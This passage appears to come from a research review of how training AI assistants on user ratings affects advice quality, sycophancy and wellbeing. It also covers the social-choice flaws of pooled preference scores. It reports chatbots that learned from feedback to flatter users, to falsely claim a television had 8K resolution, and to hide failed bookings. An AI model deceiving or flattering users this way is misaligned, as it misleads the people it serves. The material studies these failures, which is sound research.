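Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each and used the model to pick the best. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The model was therefore less biased towards such answers than raw thumbs ratings, but it did little to discourage them. If OpenAI's primary signal was similar, a small weight on user ratings would have been enough to overcome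 it.

### Reducing sycophancy without users' approval

One remedy is to have something other than the user judge the answers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was more likely to be sycophantic when the user had disagreed with it (18%, versus 9% otherwise), and people disagreed with it most often about relationships.

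Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships in which, for example, the user criticises Claude's first assessment or gives a lot of one-sided detail. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, without considering user approval.

The company then had new models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already said. Claude Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6, and its rate was also lower on other kinds of personal guidance.

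Anthropic changed many things between the two models and makes no claim about how much of the improvement came from the new training. Claude also did the grading in both training and the test, so both may miss the same problems. Less sycophancy doesn't necessarily mean better advice, since a model could learn to disagree with users who are right. Transcripts also seldom show how a relationship turned out, though interviewing people after they have received guidance, as Anthropic suggests, would help with this.

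### Ratings after the outcome is known

Another remedy is to keep asking users for ratings, but to wait until they know more. Liang and colleagues tested a version of this with a shopping assistant that could see each product's features, which the customer had to ask about. They trained one chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation. For the other, they first simulated the purchase and what the customer would learn from it, then collected the rating. A language model played the customers during training.

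The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one chatbot or the other. Each had a requirement to meet, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot once after deciding what to buy, and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
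| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Utility is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest suitable one. The two chatbots' immediate ratings were indistinguishable, although one chatbot left people much worse off. That chatbot had learned to exaggerate, for instance by falsely claiming that a television had 8K resolution.

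People who gave higher immediate ratings to the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes had generally made better purchases, but there was no significant relationship for the other chatbot. Ratings can therefore be a good measure of a model's advice until the company starts training on them.

The simulated outcomes can help without being entirely accurate. The most important requirement is that the chatbot cannot improve them by changing what it tells the customer. But while it is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution, it is very hard to simulate what will happen if somebody leaves her partner. A good decision can also turn out badly by chance, so a system would need many outcomes to learn much from them.

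The participants in this experiment learned the outcome immediately, so it did not test real delays, during which people forget the advice or never report back. A UK trial in the next section did contact people weeks later and asked about their wellbeing. One way to rely less on surveys is to use what people do. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users, suggests looking for returned purchases and cancelled bookings, though it leaves open whether this would work over long periods. It also recommends trusting a user's judgment only when the user can check the result. By that rule, a company could train on ratings of a spreadsheet formula but not of advice to confront a relative.

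### What a thumbs-down can show

OpenAI defends the signal it added as often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Users notice many faults straight away, such as code that does not run or a refusal to answer a harmless question. Ratings reveal these faults at almost no cost and on tasks that a company's own tests may not cover. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other evidence, when it decided to withdraw the update.

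But users can give a good answer a thumbs-down because they dislike what it tells them. In the booking simulations by Williams and colleagues, users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant rightly admitted that a booking had failed, and training on that feedback taught the assistant to hide failures. A thumbs-down from someone who has just been told that she owes her sister an apology may be equally misleading.

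Meta gives ratings a smaller role in training the AI characters that people chat with on its apps. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that data on users' reactions were too noisy to be the main reward, so they relied mostly on comparisons by trained annotators. They used predicted thumbs-ups only to help select example answers for training.

Even so, users engaged less with the twelfth version of the team's model, whose answers a reward model rated higher in more than 70% of comparisons. The team now treats a figure above 65% as a warning. Their A/B test caught the problem because it measured engagement rather than the score used in training, but it would not have caught flattery that kept people chatting.

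Ratings are safer for finding conversations to examine than for deciding which answers to reward. Anthropic took the conversations for its sycophancy test from those that users had shared by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it judged the answers by a separate standard. A thumbs-up on bad advice can then expose a fault that would become more common if the company rewarded it.

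## Whether following AI advice improves wellbeing

Users usually give a thumbs-up before they have acted on the advice, so researchers have to contact them again to learn what happened afterwards. Researchers also need a comparison group, because people's wellbeing changes for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a trial of this kind in July 2025. Most people who had discussed a personal problem with a chatbot reported following its advice, but two to three weeks later they were no better off than people who had talked to it about their hobbies.

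### How the UK trial worked

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships, answered 16 questions about it, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers assigned people at random to one of nine versions of the chatbot. Eight of these gave personal advice, and they covered every combination of three choices:

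- The instructions either stressed safety, drawing on methods from psychological therapy, or barely mentioned it.
- They asked for either specific, actionable advice or general advice.
- The chatbot either could or could not see the participant's demographic details, questionnaire answers and description of the problem.

This 2×2×2 design lets the researchers test each choice by comparing one half of the people who received advice with the other half, roughly 1,000 people in each. The ninth version was the control, in which about 250 people discussed a hobby or interest.

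A second model checked every reply during the conversations and replaced any that it flagged as harmful. The researchers later judged that 0.09% of all replies might have contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these replies. The trial therefore tested everyday advice that had been filtered for harmful replies. About 95% of participants completed the follow-up survey.

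### How many people followed the advice

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people who had received personal advice said they had followed it. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same.

The hobby group's figure is high for a chatbot that wasn't instructed to give advice, partly because it still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. Trying a recommended board game is easy, so many of these reports may be true. But some people may have said yes because they misremembered or thought the researchers hoped for it. The trial didn't independently check what people did.

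A rough calculation shows how much agreeable answers could inflate the 75.6% of the advice group who reported following the advice. Suppose everyone in the hobby group who reported following advice was only being agreeable, and that 59.5% of the advice group would have said yes for the same reason. The other 16.1 percentage points must then come from the remaining 40.5% of people, about 40% of whom would have followed the advice. If agreeable people are as likely as others to follow advice, the true rate for the whole group is also about 40%. If every report was accurate, it is 75.6%. The trial cannot show where the true rate lies between these figures.

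Even if people accurately reported following the chatbot's advice, that would not show that it changed what they did. Someone it told to see a doctor about a sore knee may already have been planning to go. To find out, researchers would have to ask both groups whether they had taken such steps, not just whether they had followed advice.

Giving the chatbot personal information raised reported advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%. Neither of the other two choices had a reliable effect. The instruction to give actionable advice made little measurable difference to the conversations, as the share of the chatbot's messages that contained any advice rose by only about two percentage points. That measure does not capture how specific the advice was, so people may have been indifferent to specificity, or the chatbot may have given similar advice with or without the instruction.

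People were about as likely to report following high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice they received. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the chatbot flattered them more, although the overall sycophancy score was unrelated to whether they followed the advice. These are correlations, because the researchers did not vary the stakes or the flattery.

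### What happened to people's wellbeing

Luettgau and colleagues combined 90 questions from ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. The questions covered mood, depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life. Participants answered them before the conversation, immediately after it and at the follow-up. The table compares how much the groups' scores changed, on a scale where 1 is roughly one standard deviation:

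| Comparison | When | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice vs hobby chat | Right after | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Personal advice vs hobby chat | 2–3 weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| Personalised advice vs hobby chat | 2–3 weeks later | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Personalised vs other advice | 2–3 weeks later | +0.05 | 0.01 to 0.08 |

The −0.09 in the first row is a difference between two groups, so it does not by itself show that people felt worse than before they started. It could arise because talking about hobbies cheered people up more than talking about problems did. The paper's abstract says that personal advice temporarily reduced wellbeing, while its discussion says that the conversations gave a temporary boost.

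By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. The interval's upper end is an average advantage of only about 0.04 standard deviations over hobby chat, a fairly precise null result. However, every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether personal advice is better than no conversation. The score is also very broad and includes sleep and physical symptoms, so good advice about asking for a pay rise could help someone a great deal at work and barely change it. Two to three weeks may also be too short for career benefits to appear. The trial used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is much less capable than current models.

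The researchers also asked people directly whether the advice they had followed made them feel better. The advice and hobby groups gave similar answers. In both, people who said they had followed the advice rated it about 1 point higher on a five-point scale than people who said they had not, although the question was an odd one for the second group because it assumed they had followed the advice.

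Followers' wellbeing scores also improved more. By the follow-up, the gap between followers and non-followers was 0.11 in the advice group and 0.17 in the hobby group. At least part of this gap probably reflects what the followers were like or how their conversations went, because gaps of 0.05 and 0.13 had already appeared immediately after the conversation, before anyone had time to follow any advice.

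The small benefit of personalisation is also unlikely to have come from more people following the advice. Personalisation led about 4 more people in every 100 to follow it. Even if following it raised each person's wellbeing by the full 0.11, the average would rise by less than 0.005, a tenth of the observed gain. Luettgau and colleagues think it more likely that personal information offset some of the negative effect of discussing a problem on wellbeing.

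An average can hide harm to a few people, so the researchers looked at short questionnaires for depression and anxiety that have established clinical thresholds. About 6–8% of participants got worse by these standards, but the rates were very similar in every condition, including the hobby chat, which suggests that the advice was not the cause. The study tested a single short conversation with members of the general public, so it is weak evidence about the long conversations with distressed users that have caused the most concern.

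### What rewarding compliance would have taught a system

If a company had trained its chatbot on whether people reported following its advice, personal advice would, on these results, have scored well above hobby chat. Hobby chat would have scored higher if the company had instead used wellbeing immediately after the conversation. Wellbeing two to three weeks later gives no reason to prefer either.

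Personalisation raised both advice-following and later wellbeing, so compliance is not always misleading. But the size of an increase in compliance was a poor guide to the benefit. An increase of 16 percentage points came with no detectable improvement in wellbeing, while an increase of 4 points came with a small improvement.

Training would probably weaken the connection further, because a system can raise compliance without giving better advice, for example by suggesting things that are very easy or that the user already plans to do. It may also be able to flatter people into agreeing. People's caution might not correct for this, given how readily they reported acting on high-stakes advice. However, the filter prevented the trial from testing whether they would also follow harmful advice.

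### Two weeks without AI assistants

Another way to test whether AI assistants benefit people is to block access to them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, for two weeks in one randomly chosen group and for one day in the other. Because both groups had agreed to give up some AI use, the researchers hoped their expectations and drop-out rates would be more alike.

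Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also reported more meetings in person and more social support. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. There was no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time working.

Few participants had been using ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations were relationships or personal reflection. Some wrote that, without it, they had asked family for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. The responses that companies collect would not show this loss of contact with other people. Someone who gets a good recipe may well click thumbs-up, but nothing records that she would otherwise have called her sister. The UK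 trial could not have detected the loss either, because both groups spent 20 minutes with a chatbot.

The effects are small, and participants knew which group they were in. They had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who valued it more than that are missing from the sample. Drop-out was uneven despite the one-day block, with 26% of the control group and 14% of the two-week group not completing the final survey. The researchers' adjustment for this assumes that their data explain who dropped out.

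The experiment also does not show that people would be better off without AI, because loneliness is one part of wellbeing and the broader measures did not improve significantly. But the result gives companies a reason to measure what an assistant replaces as well as how well it answers.

### What Claude users say about their lives

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) instead compares people who use its assistant, Claude, in different ways. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, asking about their life satisfaction, confidence in their abilities, self-knowledge and relationships. According to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026), about 70% said in March that their lives were going well or very well, roughly in line with surveys of the general public.

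The time people spent with Claude and the number of conversations they had were almost unrelated to their wellbeing. People who said they used AI deliberately and felt in control of their use reported higher wellbeing on all four measures. The strongest link was with self-knowledge, for which Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.36, meaning that one measure accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other.

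Anthropic says it cannot tell whether AI use affects wellbeing, wellbeing affects AI use, or something else affects both, so its findings do not show that how people use AI matters and how much they use it does not. Anthropic also measured the two differently. It took the amount of use from account records, but people rated both their intentions and their wellbeing themselves, in the same survey. People who are in a good mood, or who like to present themselves well, may score high on both, which would produce a correlation even if deliberate use had no effect.

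Between March and September, participants' average confidence in their abilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, and by 0.27 among those aged 18 to 24. Anthropic found no sign that changes in Claude use explained the decline. Diario TI's article *Anthropic* mentions changes of life stage, such as leaving university for a job, as a possible cause. It also lists the survey's limits: participants were paid volunteers, the questions were not established scales, and there was no comparison group of people who do not use Claude. People who had cut down on Claude were also more likely to skip the second survey.

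The survey and the deactivation experiment are compatible, because a user's relationships can seem unchanged to her even if she would see more of her friends without an assistant. Zhao and colleagues also found that the effect on loneliness did not depend on how much time people had been spending with AI each day, though it was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts. If that is right, comparing heavy and light users would not reveal the effect.

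### Apps designed to improve mental health

Trials of apps designed to improve mental health have had more positive results. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested an app called Flourish on 486 students at three American colleges. Its chatbot asks how the user feels, discusses it briefly and recommends an activity, such as writing a journal, going for a walk or complimenting someone. The researchers gave half the students access to the app for six weeks and asked them to use it at least twice a week. They put the others on a waiting list.

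After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 standard deviations. They also did slightly better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

This is modest evidence. The p-values for the six main positive results were all between 0.02 and 0.05, which is not very convincing for a study with this many outcomes. Students on the waiting list knew they didn't have the app, and those who had it may have felt better because someone was taking an interest in them. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third owns shares in it.

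The control group was still essential. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, so a before-and-after comparison of app users would have overstated the app's benefit. The same comparison would have understated its benefit for flourishing, because scores stayed level with the app and slipped without it. A system that learned from changes in its own users' wellbeing could make both mistakes.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Mexico. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) recruited 1,964 women with at least mild psychological distress and gave a random half free access to an app called Mindsurf. The other half received access after six months. The app combines an AI chatbot with a mood diary and guided exercises, all based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

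Over the six months, mental health was 0.29 standard deviations better in the group with the app. Half of the women in this group had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 62% of the control group. Women with the app also slept about ten minutes longer a night and missed slightly less work. Severe symptoms became less common, and more of the women saw a therapist. The researchers also told some participants, chosen at random, what they hoped to find. This did not increase the estimated effect, which suggests the women were not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

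Use of the app fell quickly while most of the benefit remained:

| | Early | Two months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the app group using it that week | 82% (week 1) | 36% | 10% |
| Improvement in mental health, in standard deviations | 0.30 (month 1) | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A second random draw gave some women six months of access and others three. Longer access increased use by 39% but brought no further benefit. Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned useful habits early and kept them up without the app. A company that judged the app by engagement would have concluded it was failing.

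Several differences could explain why these trials found benefits and the UK trial did not. The women in Mexico were distressed and so had more room to improve. They could use the app for months, and it gave them exercises to practise. The comparison also matters, because a waiting list provides nothing, whereas the UK control group had a pleasant conversation with a chatbot about hobbies. If part of an app's benefit comes from having something friendly to talk to, the hobby chatbot would provide some of it too. Neither app trial tested this or separated the chatbot's effect from that of the exercises.

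Both apps reduced loneliness, but in the American experiment loneliness fell when people gave up their assistants. This may be because Flourish recommends contact with other people, while a general assistant often removes the need to ask them for help.

### What training on wellbeing would require

Since researchers can measure these outcomes, a company could in principle train a model to improve them. The first difficulty is the size of the effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two versions of a model, at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs about

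n = 16/d²

people using each version. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand reduces this number. In the UK trial, people's wellbeing scores at different times had correlations of at least 0.89, so a company that asked the same 90 questions before and after would need only about a fifth as many:

| True difference between versions | People per version, asked only afterwards | People per version, also asked before |
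|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 180 | 37 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 330 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 1,300 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 8,300 |

The differences between two versions of a general assistant are probably closer to the bottom of the table than the top. A company with hundreds of millions of users could still find enough people, but few users would want to answer 90 questions twice, and a shorter survey would save less.

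Training requires knowing which answers helped, and a comparison of two versions doesn't show that. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem. Suppose a user has 40 conversations in three weeks and then reports on her wellbeing once. If a better style of answer would raise her wellbeing by 0.05 in total, spread evenly over the 40 conversations, changing the style of only one would raise it by 0.00125. Detecting an effect 40 times smaller takes 1,600 times as many people, or about 2 million per group even with the earlier scores. Keeping each user on one version throughout avoids this, but then the company learns only which version is better overall.

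Delay is another obstacle. Cursor can release a new code-completion model and collect fresh responses within two hours. A company that had to wait three weeks for each outcome could complete about 17 rounds of training a year. If it had to wait six months, it could complete only two, and it might have replaced the model by the time the outcomes arrived.

A company could avoid the delay by training on an early response that predicts the later outcome. Every week, the researchers in Mexico sent a WhatsApp message asking participants to choose a happy, neutral or sad face, and on average 78% replied. In the first week, women with the app were already 10 percentage points more likely to choose the happy face, an early sign of a benefit that lasted for months. But in the UK trial, participants who chatted about hobbies scored better immediately afterwards, and that advantage had disappeared by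 the follow-up. A company would therefore have to check that an early measure predicts the later one, and keep checking after a model has trained on it, because in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, shoppers' immediate ratings stopped predicting the later outcome once a model had trained on them.

Privacy also limits the data. To protect participants, Angelucci and colleagues did not see what the women wrote to the chatbot. Training on wellbeing would require a company to link people's private conversations to their reports of how they felt weeks later.

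### The case for a wellbeing mode, and objections

Anderson and colleagues argue that AI companies should nevertheless offer at least one widely available mode that they train and evaluate for long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in and choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would have to explain any disagreement, and the user could always overrule it.

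They cite the UK trial as evidence that people take advice from current assistants without benefiting from it. The trial offers less support for their remedy, because it did not test a model trained for wellbeing. Its closest test used instructions that drew on psychological therapy, and these made no detectable difference. Retraining a model might achieve more than changing its instructions, but the result also fits a simpler explanation, that one 20-minute conversation rarely changes anyone's life much. The results from Mexico are more encouraging because they show that software with a chatbot can produce lasting gains, at least for people in distress.

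Whether advice improves wellbeing also depends on what counts as wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues define it as how well a person functions over the longer term, and point out that pain can be part of a good life, as when an athlete trains hard. This definition is sensible, but it does not settle which measure to increase. A user who works every weekend may make excellent progress towards her goals but lose touch with her friends. Letting her set the goals avoids imposing someone else's idea of a good life on her, but it relies on her stated preferences, which can be a poor guide to what is good for her.

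A system rewarded for reported satisfaction could also learn to raise people's ratings without improving their lives. Persuading a user that her dull job is fine may raise her rating as much as helping her find a better one, and it is much easier. Sending the survey separately from the chatbot would not prevent this, because the user's view of her job would already have changed. Outcomes that a chatbot cannot talk people into, such as days of work missed, are safer measures but cover only part of wellbeing.

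Making the mode optional protects people's freedom to choose, but it may miss those who need it most, such as people who would rather have a sycophantic chatbot. Surveying only users also leaves out harm to other people. For example, a user may feel better after advice that leads her to treat her brother unfairly. Anderson and colleagues would add constraints to protect others, which would require the company to judge harm to people it never hears from.

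Companies may also have little financial reason to build such a mode. Anderson and colleagues note that companies with usage-based prices earn more when users keep interacting, even when less interaction would be better for them. Mindsurf mostly avoids this problem by selling subscriptions to institutions, at about $1 per user per month. Angelucci and colleagues warn that a company that depends on individual subscribers would earn little from someone who gets most of the benefit in a few weeks and then leaves.

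Many of these difficulties are smaller if a company uses wellbeing to test a model rather than to train it. Kleinberg and colleagues propose a similar role for surveys on social media. A company could give a new version to a few thousand randomly chosen users for several weeks, with their consent, and compare their wellbeing with that of users who kept the old one. The company would not need to know which answer had helped, and the model could not learn to influence the survey. The test would be most useful for changes that nobody complains about, such as an assistant becoming so convenient that people stop asking their friends for help.

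## Averaging choices from people who disagree

Comparing the average wellbeing of two groups can hide users who did badly, and pooling users' choices can hide them too. In RLHF, a company fits a single score to comparisons from many raters. LM Arena, a website that ranks AI models, works in much the same way. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, which gives each AI model one score. Its January 2024 data contained about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes each, according to Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*

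A single score for each answer would be enough if people agreed about which answers are better and differed only in their mistakes. When people want different things, the answer with the highest score can be worse on average than another answer, no matter how many people vote.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data a system learns from. In its main example, a chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps American students from low-income families pay for college. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This change helps most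 users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

The hidden context here is family income, but it could also be the instructions a rater received or the time of day. If a streaming service ignores the time of day, it combines a viewer's choices at 11.40 pm with her choices on Sunday afternoon, as if her tastes were the same at both times.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting one score to pooled choices ranks the options by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others, averaged over all of them. The proof assumes that every pair of options appears equally often, and it has two steps:

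1. The best-fitting scores must predict each option's average win rate correctly. If they predicted too low a rate for some option, raising its score would improve the fit.
2. Suppose option X has a higher average win rate than Y, but its fitted score is no higher. The Bradley–Terry formula would then predict that X does no better than Y against any other option, and no better than even against Y itself. X's predicted average could not be higher than Y's, which contradicts step 1.

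An example adapted from the same paper shows how the Borda count can go wrong. Three groups of users, who never make mistakes, value three answers as follows:

| Users | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 65% | 25% |

X has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of users prefer it to either of the other answers. But Y gets the highest score, because it beats Z 90% of the time. If nobody had compared Z with anything, X would have come first.

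The Borda count depends on how many other answers each person would rank below X, but not on how much better they think X is. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted ranking still matches the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The two rankings can differ when some options divide people more than others.

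Pooled scores can therefore favour an answer that few people like much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes three equally large groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average utility, but medium ones narrowly win the most comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this may be one reason chatbots can seem like a "safe average".

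The ranking also depends on which options people compare. Shirali and colleagues estimated how different political groups valued the answers to 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They calculated how pooled comparisons would rank the answers to each question. Changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. Collecting more data would not remove this effect.

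### Why raters may misreport their preferences

The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. In the example, everyone who likes X best also prefers Y to Z. If slightly more than a sixth of them claimed to prefer Z, Y's win rate against Z would fall below 80%, its average would fall below 60%, and X would come first. They would risk nothing by lying, because Z would still be far behind.

This lie would raise average utility, but people could use the same trick to promote a worse answer. They would need a good idea of how others are voting, which an individual paid rater usually lacks. A company that wanted to raise its own model's rank on a public leaderboard could find this out more easily.

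Some rules remove the incentive to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) discusses random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows her ranking. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's answers matter only if she is picked. But the rule doesn't account for how strongly people feel. In the example, it would choose X 60% of the time, Y 30% and Z 10%, for an average utility of 4.64, compared with 6 for always choosing X.

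### Learning a distribution instead of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a probability distribution over utilities instead of one number. One version learns a mean and a variance, and another learns the probabilities of ten utility levels. The predicted chance that someone chooses answer A over answer B is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution is higher than a random draw from B's. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the answer.

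To test this, the researchers used comparisons of chatbot answers. Half of the labels showed which answer was more helpful and half showed which was less harmful, but the models they trained could not see which question a label answered. (The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data so that the prompts would not give this away.) They then took 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked whether each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

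| Model and training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten levels, both, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, both, judged by the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging an answer by the 1st percentile means using a value near the bottom of its distribution, which penalises answers that get conflicting judgements. All of the improvement came from using this low value, since the same model did worse than the single score when answers were judged by the average of their distributions.

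Caution works here because a harmful answer should be rejected even if it is helpful. In the Pell Grant example, caution could backfire. The version with a mean and a variance assumes a symmetrical bell curve, so it would treat strong approval from a few students as a sign that others might strongly disapprove. A cautious chatbot could then mention the grant even less. It is safer to use the method to find topics on which people disagree and have someone examine them, which Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend.

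### Why one choice per person is not enough

Suppose people are choosing between answers A and B, and β is 5, so that someone who prefers an answer by the full 1.0 chooses it 99.3% of the time:

| Users | Preference | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | A by 0.2 | 73.1% |
| One quarter | B by 1.0 | 0.7% |
| Average | B by 0.10 | 55.0% |

If 75% of people prefer A by 0.2 and 25% prefer B by 1.0, A wins 55% of comparisons, although B's average utility is 0.10 higher (0.25 × 1.0 − 0.75 × 0.2). This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve is S-shaped. A preference of 0.2 moves a person's choices 23 percentage points away from an even split, but a preference five times as strong moves them only 49 points, because nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time. Averaging choices therefore gives strong preferences too little weight.

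In a second hypothetical population, everyone prefers A by 0.04, and A again wins 55% of comparisons. If each person makes only one choice, the two populations produce the same data, even though B is better on average in the first and A is better on average in the second. Average utility therefore can't be identified from one comparison per person. Fitting one score to the votes amounts to assuming that everyone prefers A by 0.04.

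Researchers have tried adding assumptions or other data. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) changes how the scores are fitted so that they depend on which option most people choose, not on the size of the majority. In simulations, this reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12% to 8%. However, the method assumes that people's differences are roughly symmetrical around the average. The example doesn't fit this assumption because a large group has a weak preference and a small group has a strong one, so the method would still choose A.

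Response times also provide information about preferences, because people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that response times can be used to recover the average preference of anonymous raters. The method relies on a model of how people decide, and a fast answer can also come from someone who is not paying attention.

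### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss in average utility with a quantity called distortion. Distortion is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, taken for the population where this ratio is worst. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average, and a distortion of 2 means users can get as little as half of it. In the paper, utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model with the same β.

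In the example, suppose the answer each person likes less is worth 0 to her. A then has an average utility of 0.15 and B has 0.25, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.67. Other populations can be worse. With one comparison per person, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.53 at β = 5 and close to β/2 when β is large. The bound compares the slope of the S-curve at its centre with its average slope out to a preference of 1.0. At β = 5, each 0.1 of a very weak preference moves the win rate by about 12 points, while each 0.1 of the strongest preference moves it by only about 5 on average.

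In the proof, a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from the rest. Everyone else gets a tiny utility from every answer except the special one. If the groups are the right size, every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the data can't distinguish the special answer from the others, even though its average utility is 2.53 times theirs.

Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative to RLHF that achieves the best possible guarantee. It treats training as a game instead of giving each answer a score. Two players each choose an answer, or a random mixture of answers, and try to choose the one people will prefer. The trained model uses a mixture that no other mixture would beat more than half the time. In the example with X, Y and Z, Nash learning would choose X, because X beats both other answers. With only A and B, it would choose A, as RLHF would.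 Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee than RLHF, but it does not always make a better choice.

| Method | Distortion when β is large | Guarantee at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, with one comparison per person | About β/2 | 2.53 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | 2.53 |
| RLHF | Between about β and β²/4 | 6.42 |

The RLHF figures assume that training can change the model without limit. In practice, engineers limit how far the model's probabilities can move from the original model's, measured by the KL divergence. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee under this limit, compared with the best model the limit allows. Gölz and colleagues showed that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β under the limit.

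In their example, people mostly compare each of two answers with a third that the original model almost never gives. The scores of the two answers then depend on how they do against the third, so they are a poor guide to which of the two is better. Because the limit prevents the model from giving the third answer often, training ends up favoring the worse of the other two.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is more favorable to RLHF. It traces the exponential growth in distortion to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model gives. When the two match and the rewards are kept within a fixed range, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for the best possible method. A company can often make the two match by having people compare the original model's answers.

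LM Arena, by contrast, shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. Gölz and colleagues warn that its ranking may be very sensitive to this. They prove that some ways of choosing which pairs to show can make the distortion of pooled scores unlimited.

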